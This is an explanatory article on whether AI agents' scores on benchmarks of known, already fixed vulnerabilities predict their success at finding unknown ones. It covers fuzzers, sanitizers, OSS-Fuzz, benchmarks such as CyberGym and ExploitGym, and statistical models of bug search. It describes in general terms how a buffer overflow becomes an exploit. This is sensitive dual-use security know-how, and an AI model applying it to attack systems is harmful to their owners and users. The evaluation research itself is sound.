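# Whether exploiting known software vulnerabilities predicts finding new ones

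## How exploiting a disclosed bug differs from finding an unknown one

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break its security rules, for example by reading another user's files or running commands on a machine without permission. For a long time, human specialists used automated tools to find these flaws and work out what an attacker could do with them. AI agents now do some of this work. An agent here is a language model that can use tools over many steps, such as opening source files, compiling a program, running it on an input, checking the result and trying again.

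Exploiting a known vulnerability and finding an unknown one overlap only in part. Researchers mostly test these agents on vulnerabilities that somebody has already found and fixed, because a fixed bug comes with a way to check the answer. Many readers of the scores infer that a model that scores higher on known bugs will find more unknown ones. Following one bug from start to finish is the easiest way to see where the two tasks differ.

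### The life of one bug

In a hypothetical example, a programmer adds caption support to an open-source image-reading library on 1 March 2021. Each image file records the length of its caption, and the new code copies that many bytes into a 256-byte space in memory without first checking the length. If the recorded length is 300, the program writes 44 bytes past the end of the space, overwriting whatever is stored there. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. It is a type of memory-safety bug, which mostly occurs in programs written in C and C++.

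The bug causes no visible problems because real photographs have short captions. The library's own tests pass, and the bug ships in several releases. During these months it is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Anyone who finds it can use it even against a fully updated machine.

On 17 January 2022 a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, produces a malformed image that crashes the library. The maintainers receive the image in a private report and add the missing check two days later. On 18 February the report becomes public, perhaps with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The bug is now an n-day (some papers say "one-day"), meaning that it has been publicly disclosed and has a fix that not everyone has installed. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your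 Own Crypto* (2021) counts a vulnerability as exploitable until the affected user installs the patch, and users often keep running old versions even after a major breach.

The dates are made up, but the intervals are typical. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) traced bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, through the projects' code histories. The median bug was fixed 324 days after it was introduced and the median fix came two days after detection. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark for AI agents, quotes the 324 days as the time a fuzzer needs to find a bug. The figure doesn't measure that, because 47% of the 8,114 bugs whose origin could be dated were already in the code before the project joined OSS-Fuzz. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) used Google's estimate of when each bug entered the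 code and found a median of five days to detection. So fuzzers catch a good share of the bugs in these records, which supply many of the test sets, within about a week.

Other bugs go undetected for longer. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that open-source vulnerabilities go undetected for about four years, though according to a footnote, the method probably skews long. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% of the security issues still had no patch 30 days after disclosure.

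### Five jobs

Getting from the library's source code to a working attack, and knowing whether the attack is worth anyone's attention, takes five different jobs.

Someone searching for an unknown bug first has to choose where to look. The caption code is a few lines in one library among thousands. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study by Nosco, Marrero and colleagues from the US armed forces and the National Security Agency, treats this choice as a separate step and gives a rule of thumb for it: P = (L × V) − (T × S). The expected profit P rises with the likelihood L and value V of success and falls with the time T and skill S the search requires. The researchers also had two teams of hackers try two strategies in successive weeks, and concluded that doing a little work on many programs is better than studying a few in depth, at least when automated tools continue the search. How people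 choose their targets therefore seems to affect how many bugs they find, apart from their skill at reading code.

The next step is to recognise the flaw, which here means noticing that the code never compares the stated length with 256. This is harder in a real project than in this example, because the copying may happen in one file and the check, if there is one, in another.

To trigger the flaw, someone must build an image that gets through all the library's earlier steps and reaches the caption code with a length that is too large. Such an input is called a proof of concept, or in some papers a "proof of vulnerability", even if it only crashes the program. Producing one for a known bug is called reproduction. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from its public report.

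A crash closes the photo viewer, but an attacker wants the viewer to run the attacker's own code. An exploit is an input or program that achieves this kind of breach. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for writing exploits, describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack". The exploit writer has to work out what sits in memory beside the overflowing space and use limited control over the program to gain more. The writer also has to get past mitigations, which are standard defences that make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it, for instance by loading a program's code and data at random addresses.

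The last job is judging whether the flaw matters. It may be in code that outsiders can't reach, or it may only stop a program. Ding and Le Goues sorted 23,907 bugs from OSS-Fuzz by type and found that 52% mainly threatened availability, by making a program crash or hang. Only 2% were overflows that write to memory, like the one in the caption code. Such overflows can let an attacker run code.

People and tools do not always do these tasks in this order. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that first build an understanding of the target, then narrow the scope, form a hypothesis about a flaw and try to verify it. A fuzzer triggers a bug before anyone knows what is wrong, and a person then works backwards from the crash to find the cause.

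The amount of work left depends on what the searcher starts with. In the table, "bug report" means a written description without a working input, which is all many public reports contain.

| Starting point | Choose where to look | Recognise the flaw | Trigger it | Turn it into an exploit | Judge whether it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Done | Done | To do | To do | Partly done |
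| Patch | Done | Partly done | To do | To do | Partly done |
| Crashing input | Done | Partly done | Done | To do | To do |
| Only the code | To do | To do | To do | To do | To do |

In the "partly done" cells, the available information helps but leaves some work to do. A patch shows which lines changed, but the reader still has to infer what was wrong with the old ones. A crashing input shows where the program stopped, which can be some distance from the mistake. If a maintainer has already written up or repaired a bug, at least one person has judged it worth the effort. For benchmarks, the bottom row slightly overstates what the searcher does. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues can withhold the description and provide only the code, but they chose that version of the program because it contains a bug.

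An agent that starts from a bug report therefore skips the first two jobs, which are what distinguish finding an unknown bug from exploiting a known one. If scores on known bugs do predict discovery, it must be because both tasks require some of the same work, chiefly triggering the bug, or because both draw on a general skill with code. Both explanations are plausible. A searcher who can't build a working input will also struggle to prove a discovery, and triggering a flaw from a two-line description requires reading a good deal of the surrounding program.

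### Fuzzers, sanitizers and OSS-Fuzz

The caption overflow might not crash the library, since the 44 stray bytes may land on something unimportant. Developers catch such errors with sanitizers, which are checks compiled into a program that stop it and report the error when it misuses memory. According to its documentation, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, a common sanitizer, detects errors including reads and writes outside a permitted space, use of memory the program has already released, and releasing the same memory twice. A program with these checks typically runs at half its normal speed.

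Fuzzers supply the inputs. The usual kind, the coverage-guided fuzzer, starts from a pool of sample files and repeats a short loop, which Ding and Le Goues set out step by step:

1. Pick a file from the pool and change it slightly, perhaps by flipping a single bit.
2. Run the program on the changed file and record which parts of the code it reached.
3. If the program crashes or a sanitizer stops it, report the file.
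4. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, add it to the pool.

The fuzzer works without any information about the program's purpose. When an input file reaches new code, the fuzzer makes further changes to that file, which lets it get deeper into the program.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously and for free. A project's developers write small entry points for the fuzzers to pass inputs through. When an input causes a crash, Google's system checks whether the bug is a duplicate, trims the input, searches the project's history for the change that introduced the bug, and files a private report. It reruns the input periodically to see whether a fix works. The report becomes public 90 days after discovery or 30 days after a fix, whichever comes first. By May 2025, according to its project page, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000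 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

This archive holds nearly everything a test question needs: a vulnerable version of a program, a repaired version, the repair itself and an input that causes the crash. Wang and colleagues took CyberGym's 1,507 questions from it, covering 188 projects, and the makers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have used the benchmark in their models' published safety and capability documents. ExploitGym's 520 questions about ordinary programs come largely from the same archive. To write CyberGym's questions, Wang and colleagues had a language model rephrase the developers' note on each fix, and they threw out bugs whose notes lacked enough detail on matters such as the flaw's approximate location and root cause. This makes the questions fair, but it also means that in the main version of the test the agent always receives a usable hint from someone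 who already understood the bug.

The archive is also a biased sample of bugs. A memory flaw enters it only if a fuzzer reached the faulty code and a sanitizer detected the damage. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes bugs that fuzzers missed. A researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework that OSS-Fuzz had covered for seven years, where the fuzzers had exercised only about 19% of the code. Other bugs survive because they need an input of more than two gigabytes, or take longer to trigger than the fraction of a second that a fuzzer allows each run. The author picked these cases because bugs had survived in them, so they don't show how often this happens. Using a broader measure, Keller and colleagues found that in projects with at least one classified CVE entry, only 9.2% of OSS-Fuzz's finds were of the same type as any of the project's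 catalogued vulnerabilities, even with generous matching.

In a project that has run fuzzers for years, the undiscovered bugs are disproportionately ones that fuzzers miss, while a test built from OSS-Fuzz reports contains only bugs that fuzzers caught. An agent could be good at both kinds, but a high score on such a test is weaker evidence that it can find the bugs fuzzers miss than it would be if the test's bugs had been drawn at random.

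### Checking an answer and checking a discovery

Checking whether an agent has reproduced a known bug is nearly mechanical. The tester runs the agent's input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program, both with sanitizers enabled. If only the unpatched version crashes, the crash must depend on something the patch changed, so the agent has reproduced the bug. If neither version crashes, the agent has failed.

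CyberGym counts an input as a failure if it crashes both the vulnerable and the patched versions of a program, even though such an input may reveal an incomplete patch or a second bug. Wang and colleagues examined such inputs and found examples of each, including previously unreported vulnerabilities. Because CyberGym measures success only on the assigned bug, a real discovery can lower an agent's score.

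Exploits need a different check, because a sanitizer would halt the program at the first memory error and prevent the attack. Wang, Schiller and colleagues rebuild the programs without sanitizers and place a secret value where only unauthorised code can read it. A second AI agent then checks whether the exploit used the intended bug or an easier one.

Comparing versions can also show that an apparent discovery is a known bug. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark built on fixed versions of Android applications, one agent broke a login check in an older release. Its exploit worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one, which matched it to a CVE entry from November 2023. The paper classes the result as exploit construction, "not a novel-discovery event". Using old releases makes grading reliable, but the model's training data may have included public accounts of their flaws,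 a problem known as contamination.

A new flaw has no repaired version to compare against, so somebody has to confirm it first. Even fuzzers, which always provide an input, produce some crashes that nobody can reliably repeat. Ding and Le Goues put these at 13% of OSS-Fuzz's reports and found that developers had left 86% of those crashes unfixed. Agents that read code can also report flaws that do not exist. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, contrast the "high rate of false positives" from agent-only scanners with a "near-zero" rate for OSS-Fuzz. They give no figures, and they were announcing a Google product built on OSS-Fuzz. Keller and colleagues note that fuzzers raise false alarms too, for instance by simulating a situation that could never arise.

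Someone looking for unknown bugs also has to rule out duplicates, because one mistake can produce many different crashing inputs and someone else may have reported it already. Within months of launching OSS-Fuzz, Google (2017) recorded at least one bug that an outside researcher had found independently.

Assessing severity takes even longer, and CVE entries are a poor guide to it. Ding and Le Goues found entries for only 98 of the 23,907 bugs they studied, although thousands of the others involved serious memory errors, because people rarely request them. Two teams could therefore report very different numbers of "new vulnerabilities" for the same month's work if one counted crashing inputs and the other counted CVE entries.

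## What mathematical models of bug search predict

An agent that doubles its score on known bugs may not find twice as many unknown ones. The result depends on which part of the work it got better at and on how hard the remaining bugs are to find. Two small models help explain this. One splits success into stages, and the other treats a search for bugs as repeated draws from an urn.

### Success as a product of three chances

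For any one bug, the chance that an agent starting from the code alone ends up with a working exploit is

P(locate) × P(trigger, given location) × P(exploit, given trigger)

Locating a bug includes both choosing where to look and recognizing the flaw. The product follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for every bug, though the three values differ from bug to bug. When a task names the bug, the first factor is near 1, or a little lower if the description is vague and the agent still has to find the faulty lines. CyberGym requires only a crash, so the score on its main version comes close to measuring the second factor alone.

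Suppose two hypothetical agents, A and B, are looking for the same bug. A locates it in 5% of attempts and, once it has, triggers it 40% of the time. B locates it in only 1% of attempts but then triggers it 80% of the time. On a test where the agents are told what the bug is, A scores 40% and B scores 80%. When they have to find the bug themselves, A triggers it in 2% of attempts and B in 0.8%. A therefore succeeds 2.5 times as often as B at finding and triggering the bug, despite scoring half as high on the test.

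Real agents probably differ less sharply than this, since skill with code helps with both finding and exploiting bugs. Getting better at exploitation also raises success by the same proportion whether or not the task names the bug. If A's chance of exploiting a bug it has located rises from 40% to 60%, its success rate goes up by half on both kinds of task. But a test that names the bug doesn't measure the chance of finding it, so an agent with a given score could have almost any chance of finding the bug on its own.

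*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI bug-finding, accepts replays of known bugs as a regression test (a check that a tool still works) but not as a measure of discovery. A model may recognise a bug when given the right files, but need many failed runs to assemble those files itself. The paper instead recommends measuring how long a system takes to reach its first useful finding on a given budget.

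A bug search can also fail because the searcher never inspects the faulty code, or inspects it and misses the flaw. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had AI models look for bugs in compiled parts of Windows and logged which functions (named blocks of code) they inspected. Each model had inspected between 40% and 71% of the faulty functions that it never named in a successful report, which was 3.0 to 6.9 times its inspection rate for functions in general. So the models were much better than chance at choosing where to look, but they often missed the flaw in a function they had inspected.

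### Search as repeated draws

The second model ignores the stages and gives each bug i a single probability, pᵢ, that one attempt hits it. For a fuzzer, an attempt is one generated input. The model suits fuzzers well because a fuzzer triggers a bug before anyone has located it.

If the attempts are independent and pᵢ stays fixed, hitting a given bug takes 1/pᵢ attempts on average. The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance of having hit it by then is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the bugs gives the expected number of different bugs found:

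S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Take a program with eight bugs, each ten times harder to hit than the one before.

| Chance per attempt | Average attempts needed | Chance of a hit within 10,000 attempts | Chance of a hit within 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻² | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
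| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| **Expected bugs found** | | **3.74** | **4.74** |

Someone who can make ten times as many attempts per hour will find any given bug ten times sooner, but will find only one more bug in the same amount of time. Finding another takes a further tenfold increase, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs.

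This depends on how the bugs are spread across levels of difficulty. If all eight had a 10⁻⁵ chance of being found on each attempt, the expected number found would rise from 0.76 after 10,000 attempts to 5.06 after 100,000. It also depends on how many bugs there are. With a hundred bugs at each level of difficulty instead of one, each tenfold increase in effort would find a hundred more bugs. The effort required would still grow exponentially with the number of bugs found, but a searcher could find many before noticing the growth.

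### The fuzzing experiments

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested these relationships on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer four times on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, for six hours each time. They ran it 20 times on each of the 25 programs in a Google test suite, all of which contain at least one known vulnerability. They ran a second fuzzer, AFL, ten times on each of six larger programs, for 96 hours or more.

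To estimate the effect of adding machines, the researchers divided the time of every event in a recorded six-hour run by eight, because eight machines can try as many inputs in 45 minutes as one machine can in six hours. This assumes that the machines share their progress instantly and without overhead. In a smaller experiment with real parallel runs, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their pools of useful inputs did hardly better than 32 fuzzers that learned nothing from their results.

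In the test suite, each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities, and a straight line accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The number of OSS-Fuzz runs that ended in a crash grew in the same way. For the six larger programs, Böhme and Falk used the number of inputs that AFL kept in place of a bug count. Three of these programs showed the same pattern, and in the other three returns diminished even faster.

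They also report that 512 machines would find in under a minute the same vulnerabilities that one machine took five hours and 40 minutes to find. That figure is less informative than it looks, because dividing every time by 512 is bound to produce it.

Böhme and Falk conclude that rediscovering known vulnerabilities takes little computing power and finding new ones takes a lot. They count a vulnerability as known if the same fuzzer has already found it in an earlier run, so their result does not directly answer whether scores on known bugs predict discovery. All the vulnerabilities in the test suite were public, and the "new" ones were new only to that run. LibFuzzer also stops at its first crash, so each program could supply only one bug per run, and the results reflect differences in difficulty between programs more than between bugs in the same program.

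An agent raises its benchmark score by solving bugs it has not solved before. If the bugs vary widely in difficulty, the effort needed for each further gain grows exponentially, as it does when searching for new bugs. Known bugs differ from undiscovered ones in the hints that come with them and in how they were chosen for the test.

Böhme and Falk say that the effort rises exponentially because a few bugs are very easy to hit and many are extremely rare. They simulated up to 1,000 bugs with chances spread evenly over 32 successive halvings, and each doubling of effort added about the same number of finds. They say that the law fails if every bug is equally likely to be found or only one exists. Yet they also compare bug search to collecting baseball cards, which gets harder towards the end even when every card is equally common. A blog post, *how long must i test*, argues that the paper gives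 two contradictory explanations of the exponential rise. Only the explanation based on unequal chances reproduces the straight lines.

Under other unequal distributions, the effort needed grows more slowly. *NOVA* (2026), a general model of discovery by AI, assumes that the chance of making the k-th easiest discovery is proportional to 1/k^α. The total effort needed for D discoveries then grows as D^α. With α at 1.2, its illustrative value for research mathematics, ten times the effort yields almost seven times as many discoveries. *NOVA* describes its values of α as heuristic, and none of them comes from software bugs. Still, the difference between seven times as many discoveries and only one more shows how much any forecast depends on the rare bugs, for which there is the least data.

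### Estimating what is left

Two estimation methods use repeats. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows one of them from ecology, where researchers catch insects in a forest and estimate how many species they have missed. In the paper's version, the fuzzer's inputs are the insects, and a species is any property that inputs can share, such as the path they take through the program or the bug they trigger.

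According to the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next input belongs to an unseen species is approximately f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. The estimate comes from imagining that one of the n inputs, picked at random, came last. That input would have counted as new only if no other input belonged to its species, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the estimate to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used it in their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

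Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths that only one input had taken, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours there were 95 such paths among 124.8 million inputs, and the chance had dropped to 0.8 in a million. The expected wait for a new path rose from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

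AFL found no crashes during the week, but Böhme argues that the estimate is still useful. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug must belong to an unseen species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. The limit applies only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate and errors that the sanitizer can detect.

A related formula estimates the total number of species by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. It gives about 6,370 paths after 12 hours, about 5,200 after a day and 5,408 after the full week. The estimate stabilizes with enough data, but 12 hours and 60 million inputs weren't enough.

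Capture–recapture, the other method, needs two searches. If one team finds n₁ bugs, another finds n₂, and m bugs are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

The estimate treats the second team's list as a sample of all the bugs, so the share of that list that the first team also found, m/n₂, should be close to the share of all bugs that the first team found, n₁/N. If the teams find 40 and 30 bugs with 12 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 58 different bugs, so about 42 remain. The same method could be applied to two AI agents searching the programs in CyberGym.

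The formula assumes that every bug is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Suppose a program has 40 easy bugs, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 400 hard ones, which each has a 2% chance of finding. Each team will find about 44 bugs, and about 33 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 60, though there are 440. Both teams would conclude that they had nearly finished, when neither had found about 385 of the bugs. If both teams favour the easy bugs, the estimate is better treated as a minimum. If they use very different methods, their lists can overlap so little that the estimate is too high.

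### Bugs that survived earlier searches

Bugs that are easy to hit get found and fixed first. In the eight-bug program, the chance that an attempt finds a new bug falls from about 1 in 9 on the first attempt to about 1 in 213,000 after 100,000 attempts. A benchmark built from the bugs found by then would consist mostly of bugs with a 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵ chance of being hit per attempt, while the bugs left in the code would mostly be rarer. An agent with the same hit rates as the fuzzer could solve nearly the whole benchmark and find almost nothing in the current version of the program.

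Böhme's main hypothesis may offer a partial remedy. He proposes that almost all the information about undiscovered species lies in the rare species already discovered. His evidence concerns paths through programs, not vulnerabilities. If the hypothesis also holds for vulnerabilities, an agent's results on the few bugs that fuzzers barely managed to find would predict discovery better than its average score.

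A bug's rarity also depends on who or what is looking for it. As Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues note in *Reachable Coverage* (2023), a fuzzer can't find bugs in code that it can't reach. For such a bug pᵢ is zero, so adding machines doesn't help. Someone who reads the source may find the same bug easily. One researcher found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer this way after it had been fuzzed for seven years. A bug that has survived fuzzing therefore isn't necessarily hard for an agent to find.

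If agents do find different kinds of bugs from those that earlier searchers found, their first sweeps through old code should turn up many long-lived bugs, and progress should slow as they use up the ones that are easy for them. There is some evidence of the initial surge. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined a decade of public records in the preprint *SoK* and found that reports of severe bugs that had survived ten years or more in widely used code became several times more frequent in 2026. A large increase in the number of people searching could also have caused this rise.

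Lbath and colleagues consider it an open question whether the supply of bugs eventually runs down. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reviews two older studies with differing results. Ozment and Schechter followed the OpenBSD operating system through 15 releases over 7.5 years and found that reports of vulnerabilities in its original code fell significantly, although half of those vulnerabilities had lasted at least 2.6 years. Rescorla found that vulnerability discoveries in two web servers, Apache and IIS, continued at a roughly steady rate.

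The urn model also assumes a fixed set of bugs, but programmers keep adding more. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats hidden bugs as a pool that shrinks when someone discovers a bug or removes or rewrites faulty code, and grows when new code adds bugs. As long as new bugs keep arriving, the pool may never empty. The age of the code therefore matters for transfer. Nobody has yet filtered out the easy bugs in code written last week, so its undiscovered bugs should resemble a benchmark's more closely than those in a library that has been fuzzed for years.

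Nosco and colleagues found that teams did better by working a little on many programs. The same reasoning helps explain this result, because a program that nobody has searched still contains its easy bugs.

### Searchers that read and learn

The formula for S(n) holds only if attempts are independent and the chances stay the same. Even ordinary fuzzers break the second condition, because they keep inputs that reach new code and build on them. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before six hours. Then AFL reached a new part of the program, and the count climbed to about 5,000 by the 12th hour. Estimates made just before such a jump will be too low. Böhme found that the jumps became smaller and less frequent as a run went on.

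Tools that use symbolic execution are at the other extreme. They work through a program's possible paths one by one and never take the same path twice, so counting repeats is pointless. Böhme says explicitly that his framework does not apply to them.

An AI agent falls between the two. Within a run, it keeps track of what it has read and has no reason to report the same bug again. But when someone restarts it from scratch, its results vary a good deal, much as if it were drawing from an urn. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could rediscover 95 vulnerabilities that AI systems had originally found, giving each model four identical passes. When a model found a bug at all, 62% of the time it missed that bug in at least one of the four passes. In the Windows study, two of the models filed 31 reports that added no new bug, and 20 of those were valid duplicates. The Good–Turing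 estimate needs repeats of this kind, provided that they come from separate runs.

Other results fit the urn model less well. Across the 84 searches in the Windows study, the number of different bugs found had almost no correlation with the number of functions inspected (−0.04) and a weak one with the number of test runs on a virtual machine (+0.29). If each function read were a random draw, searches that read more functions should have found more bugs. However, the searches used several models and 12 targets, and combining them could hide a stronger relationship within a single model or target.

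The chances pᵢ also vary from one model to another, so repeating a search with one model mostly gives another chance to find the bugs that model is good at finding. In *HoF-Bench*, one pass from each of the four leading models covered an expected 68 of the 95 vulnerabilities, slightly more than the 65 covered by four passes of the best single model. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while the best model's four passes cost $128.

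Several security researchers raised a related objection when Böhme and Falk published their results. Cornelius Aschermann, who works on fuzzing, pointed out that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, and that better ways of changing inputs or learning from results can reduce the effort needed "by orders of magnitude". In the eight-bug program, the gain depends heavily on which bugs become easier to find. If greater skill makes every bug ten times easier to hit, the effect is the same as making ten times as many attempts, and 10,000 attempts find about 4.74 bugs instead of 3.74. If a new method instead does nothing for the four easiest bugs but raises the chance of hitting each of the other four to 10⁻⁴, the same 10,000 attempts find about 6.2. The score on a benchmark made up of the three easiest bugs would be 100% both before and after this change.

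## Earlier tests with planted and historical bugs

Long before anyone tested a language model, developers of fuzzers had to ask whether results on known bugs carry over to unknown ones. Running two tools on live software shows what each one found but not what it missed. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) argued in *LAVA* that measuring a tool's miss rate or false alarms requires programs whose bugs are already known. Researchers have created such programs either by planting new bugs in working code or by putting old bugs back.

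### Planted bugs

LAVA plants bugs automatically. It runs a program on a sample file and tracks where each byte of the file ends up. It then finds stored bytes that barely affect which code runs next. LAVA adds code later in the program that misuses memory if those bytes hold a specific value. Since LAVA sets the value, it can also produce a file that triggers the bug. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) reports thousands of bugs planted this way in programs of 10,000 to two million lines.

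The secret value makes these bugs artificially hard to hit. If it is four bytes long, a random guess has a one in 256⁴ chance of being right, or about one in 4.3 billion. Some fuzzers split the comparison so that the program checks one byte at a time. Each correct byte then takes the program into new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input. It now needs about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all, provided it is changing the right bytes. Splitting the comparison makes LAVA's bugs about four million times easier to hit, but it doesn't help find a missing length check like the one in the caption code.

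Bundt and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, compared planted bugs with real ones by running eight fuzzers on 16 programs for more than 733,000 processor-hours, or about 84 years. The planted bugs were easier to find, judged by median time to discovery, and were also easier than recently discovered bugs. The researchers still consider planted bugs useful for showing which obstacles stop which fuzzers, and they recommend making the bugs resistant to comparison splitting and varying their locations. If planted bugs are easier, the share that a tool finds will overstate its success on real ones, though the tests could still rank the tools correctly.

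*FIXREVERTER* (2022) describes a more realistic way of planting bugs. The tool searches a program for code that matches a common type of fix, checks that certain conditions hold, and undoes the fix, leaving code that looks as if a programmer forgot something.

### Old bugs put back

*Magma* (2020), a benchmark by Hazimeh and colleagues, takes real bugs that developers have already fixed and reinserts each one into a more recent version of the same program. The first release had 118 bugs in seven programs, and the 2025 release has 127 in nine, according to *The Impact of Magma* (2026).

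Magma records separately when a fuzzer first runs the faulty code and when it first triggers the bug. In the original week-long tests of seven fuzzers, all seven reached three of the harder bugs in under a minute, but each of these bugs was triggered by only one fuzzer within the week. The two fuzzers that found another bug took about 139 and 155 hours on average to reach the faulty code, then triggered the bug at once. A tool's score on Magma therefore combines two parts of finding a bug, reaching the faulty code and triggering the bug, and two tools could earn the same score by being good at different parts.

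These bugs are more realistic than LAVA's, but the set, like the OSS-Fuzz archive, includes only bugs that somebody managed to find.

### Trials that put tools in the wrong order

Even with a good set of bugs, a comparison can be poor. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined the experiments in 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every one. Their own experiments showed that such problems can lead to wrong or misleading conclusions about a fuzzer. According to slides for a later talk, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies*, they compared the fuzzer AFL with an enhanced version, AFLFast, on five programs. They made about 30 runs of 24 hours each and varied the fuzzers' starting files. They then used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of one tool with every run of the other, to judge whether one tool won more often than chance would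 explain.

An example shows why they needed so many runs. Suppose tool A finds a certain bug in 50% of its runs and tool B finds it in 40%. If each runs once, A is ahead 30% of the time, B 20% of the time, and they tie otherwise. After 20 runs each, ties are rare, but there is still about a one in five chance that B will have found the bug more often. Establishing a modest difference on a single bug takes far more than 20 runs, which is one reason to test on many bugs.

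A fuzzer's ranking also depends on how long the test runs. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) ranked ten fuzzers by the bugs they had found after one hour and again after 23 hours, and the two rankings agreed only moderately. The ranking after 12 hours was very close to the final one. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff and colleagues, 2022) found that the ranking also depends on the programs and starting files. With larger programs, or starting files that already reach more of the code, AFL would move up the ranking and LibFuzzer would move down.

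### Correlation and agreement in ranking

Fuzzers often find no bugs, so researchers compare them by coverage, the amount of code they run. Coverage is a stand-in for bug-finding, much as scores on known bugs are a stand-in for discovery. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman tested how good a stand-in it is by running the ten fuzzers 20 times each on 24 programs from OSS-Fuzz, which took about 13 years of processor time. They identified the bugs afterwards, narrowing 341,595 bug reports down to 235 distinct bugs, rather than fixing a list of targets in advance. Seven of the programs yielded none, even though the researchers had chosen versions with an unusually high number of recorded bugs.

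The correlation between coverage and bugs found averaged 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers ranked the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.50. Three hypothetical fuzzers show how both can be true. Coverage here is measured in branches, the alternative paths at each decision in the code.

| Fuzzer | Branches after 1 hour | After 8 hours | After 23 hours | Bugs after 1 hour | After 8 hours | After 23 hours |
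|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In every row, bugs rise whenever coverage rises, so the rank correlation over time is a perfect 1. But after 23 hours the order by coverage is A, B, C and the order by bugs is B, A, C. The usual formula for agreement between two rankings of n tools is

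agreement = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a tool's two ranks. A and B each differ by one place and C by none, so the agreement is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. Anyone choosing a fuzzer by coverage would pick A, although B found nearly twice as many bugs.

The 0.91 correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Böhme and colleagues calculated it from each fuzzer's progress over time on each program. Coverage and bugs found are both running totals that can never fall, so they were almost bound to rise together. Similarly, if each new generation of AI models does better both on benchmarks and at discovery, the two will correlate strongly over the years, whether or not benchmark scores predict which of two current models is better at discovery.

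Coverage and bug counts agreed more often when the differences between fuzzers were large. Böhme and colleagues looked at pairs of fuzzers that differed by more than chance on both measures. The measures favoured different fuzzers on about 11% of programs. Under the strictest test of significance, this fell to about 4%, but only 11 of the 45 pairs met that test on enough programs. A stand-in measure is therefore fairly good evidence of which tool is better when the gap is wide, but poor evidence when it is narrow.

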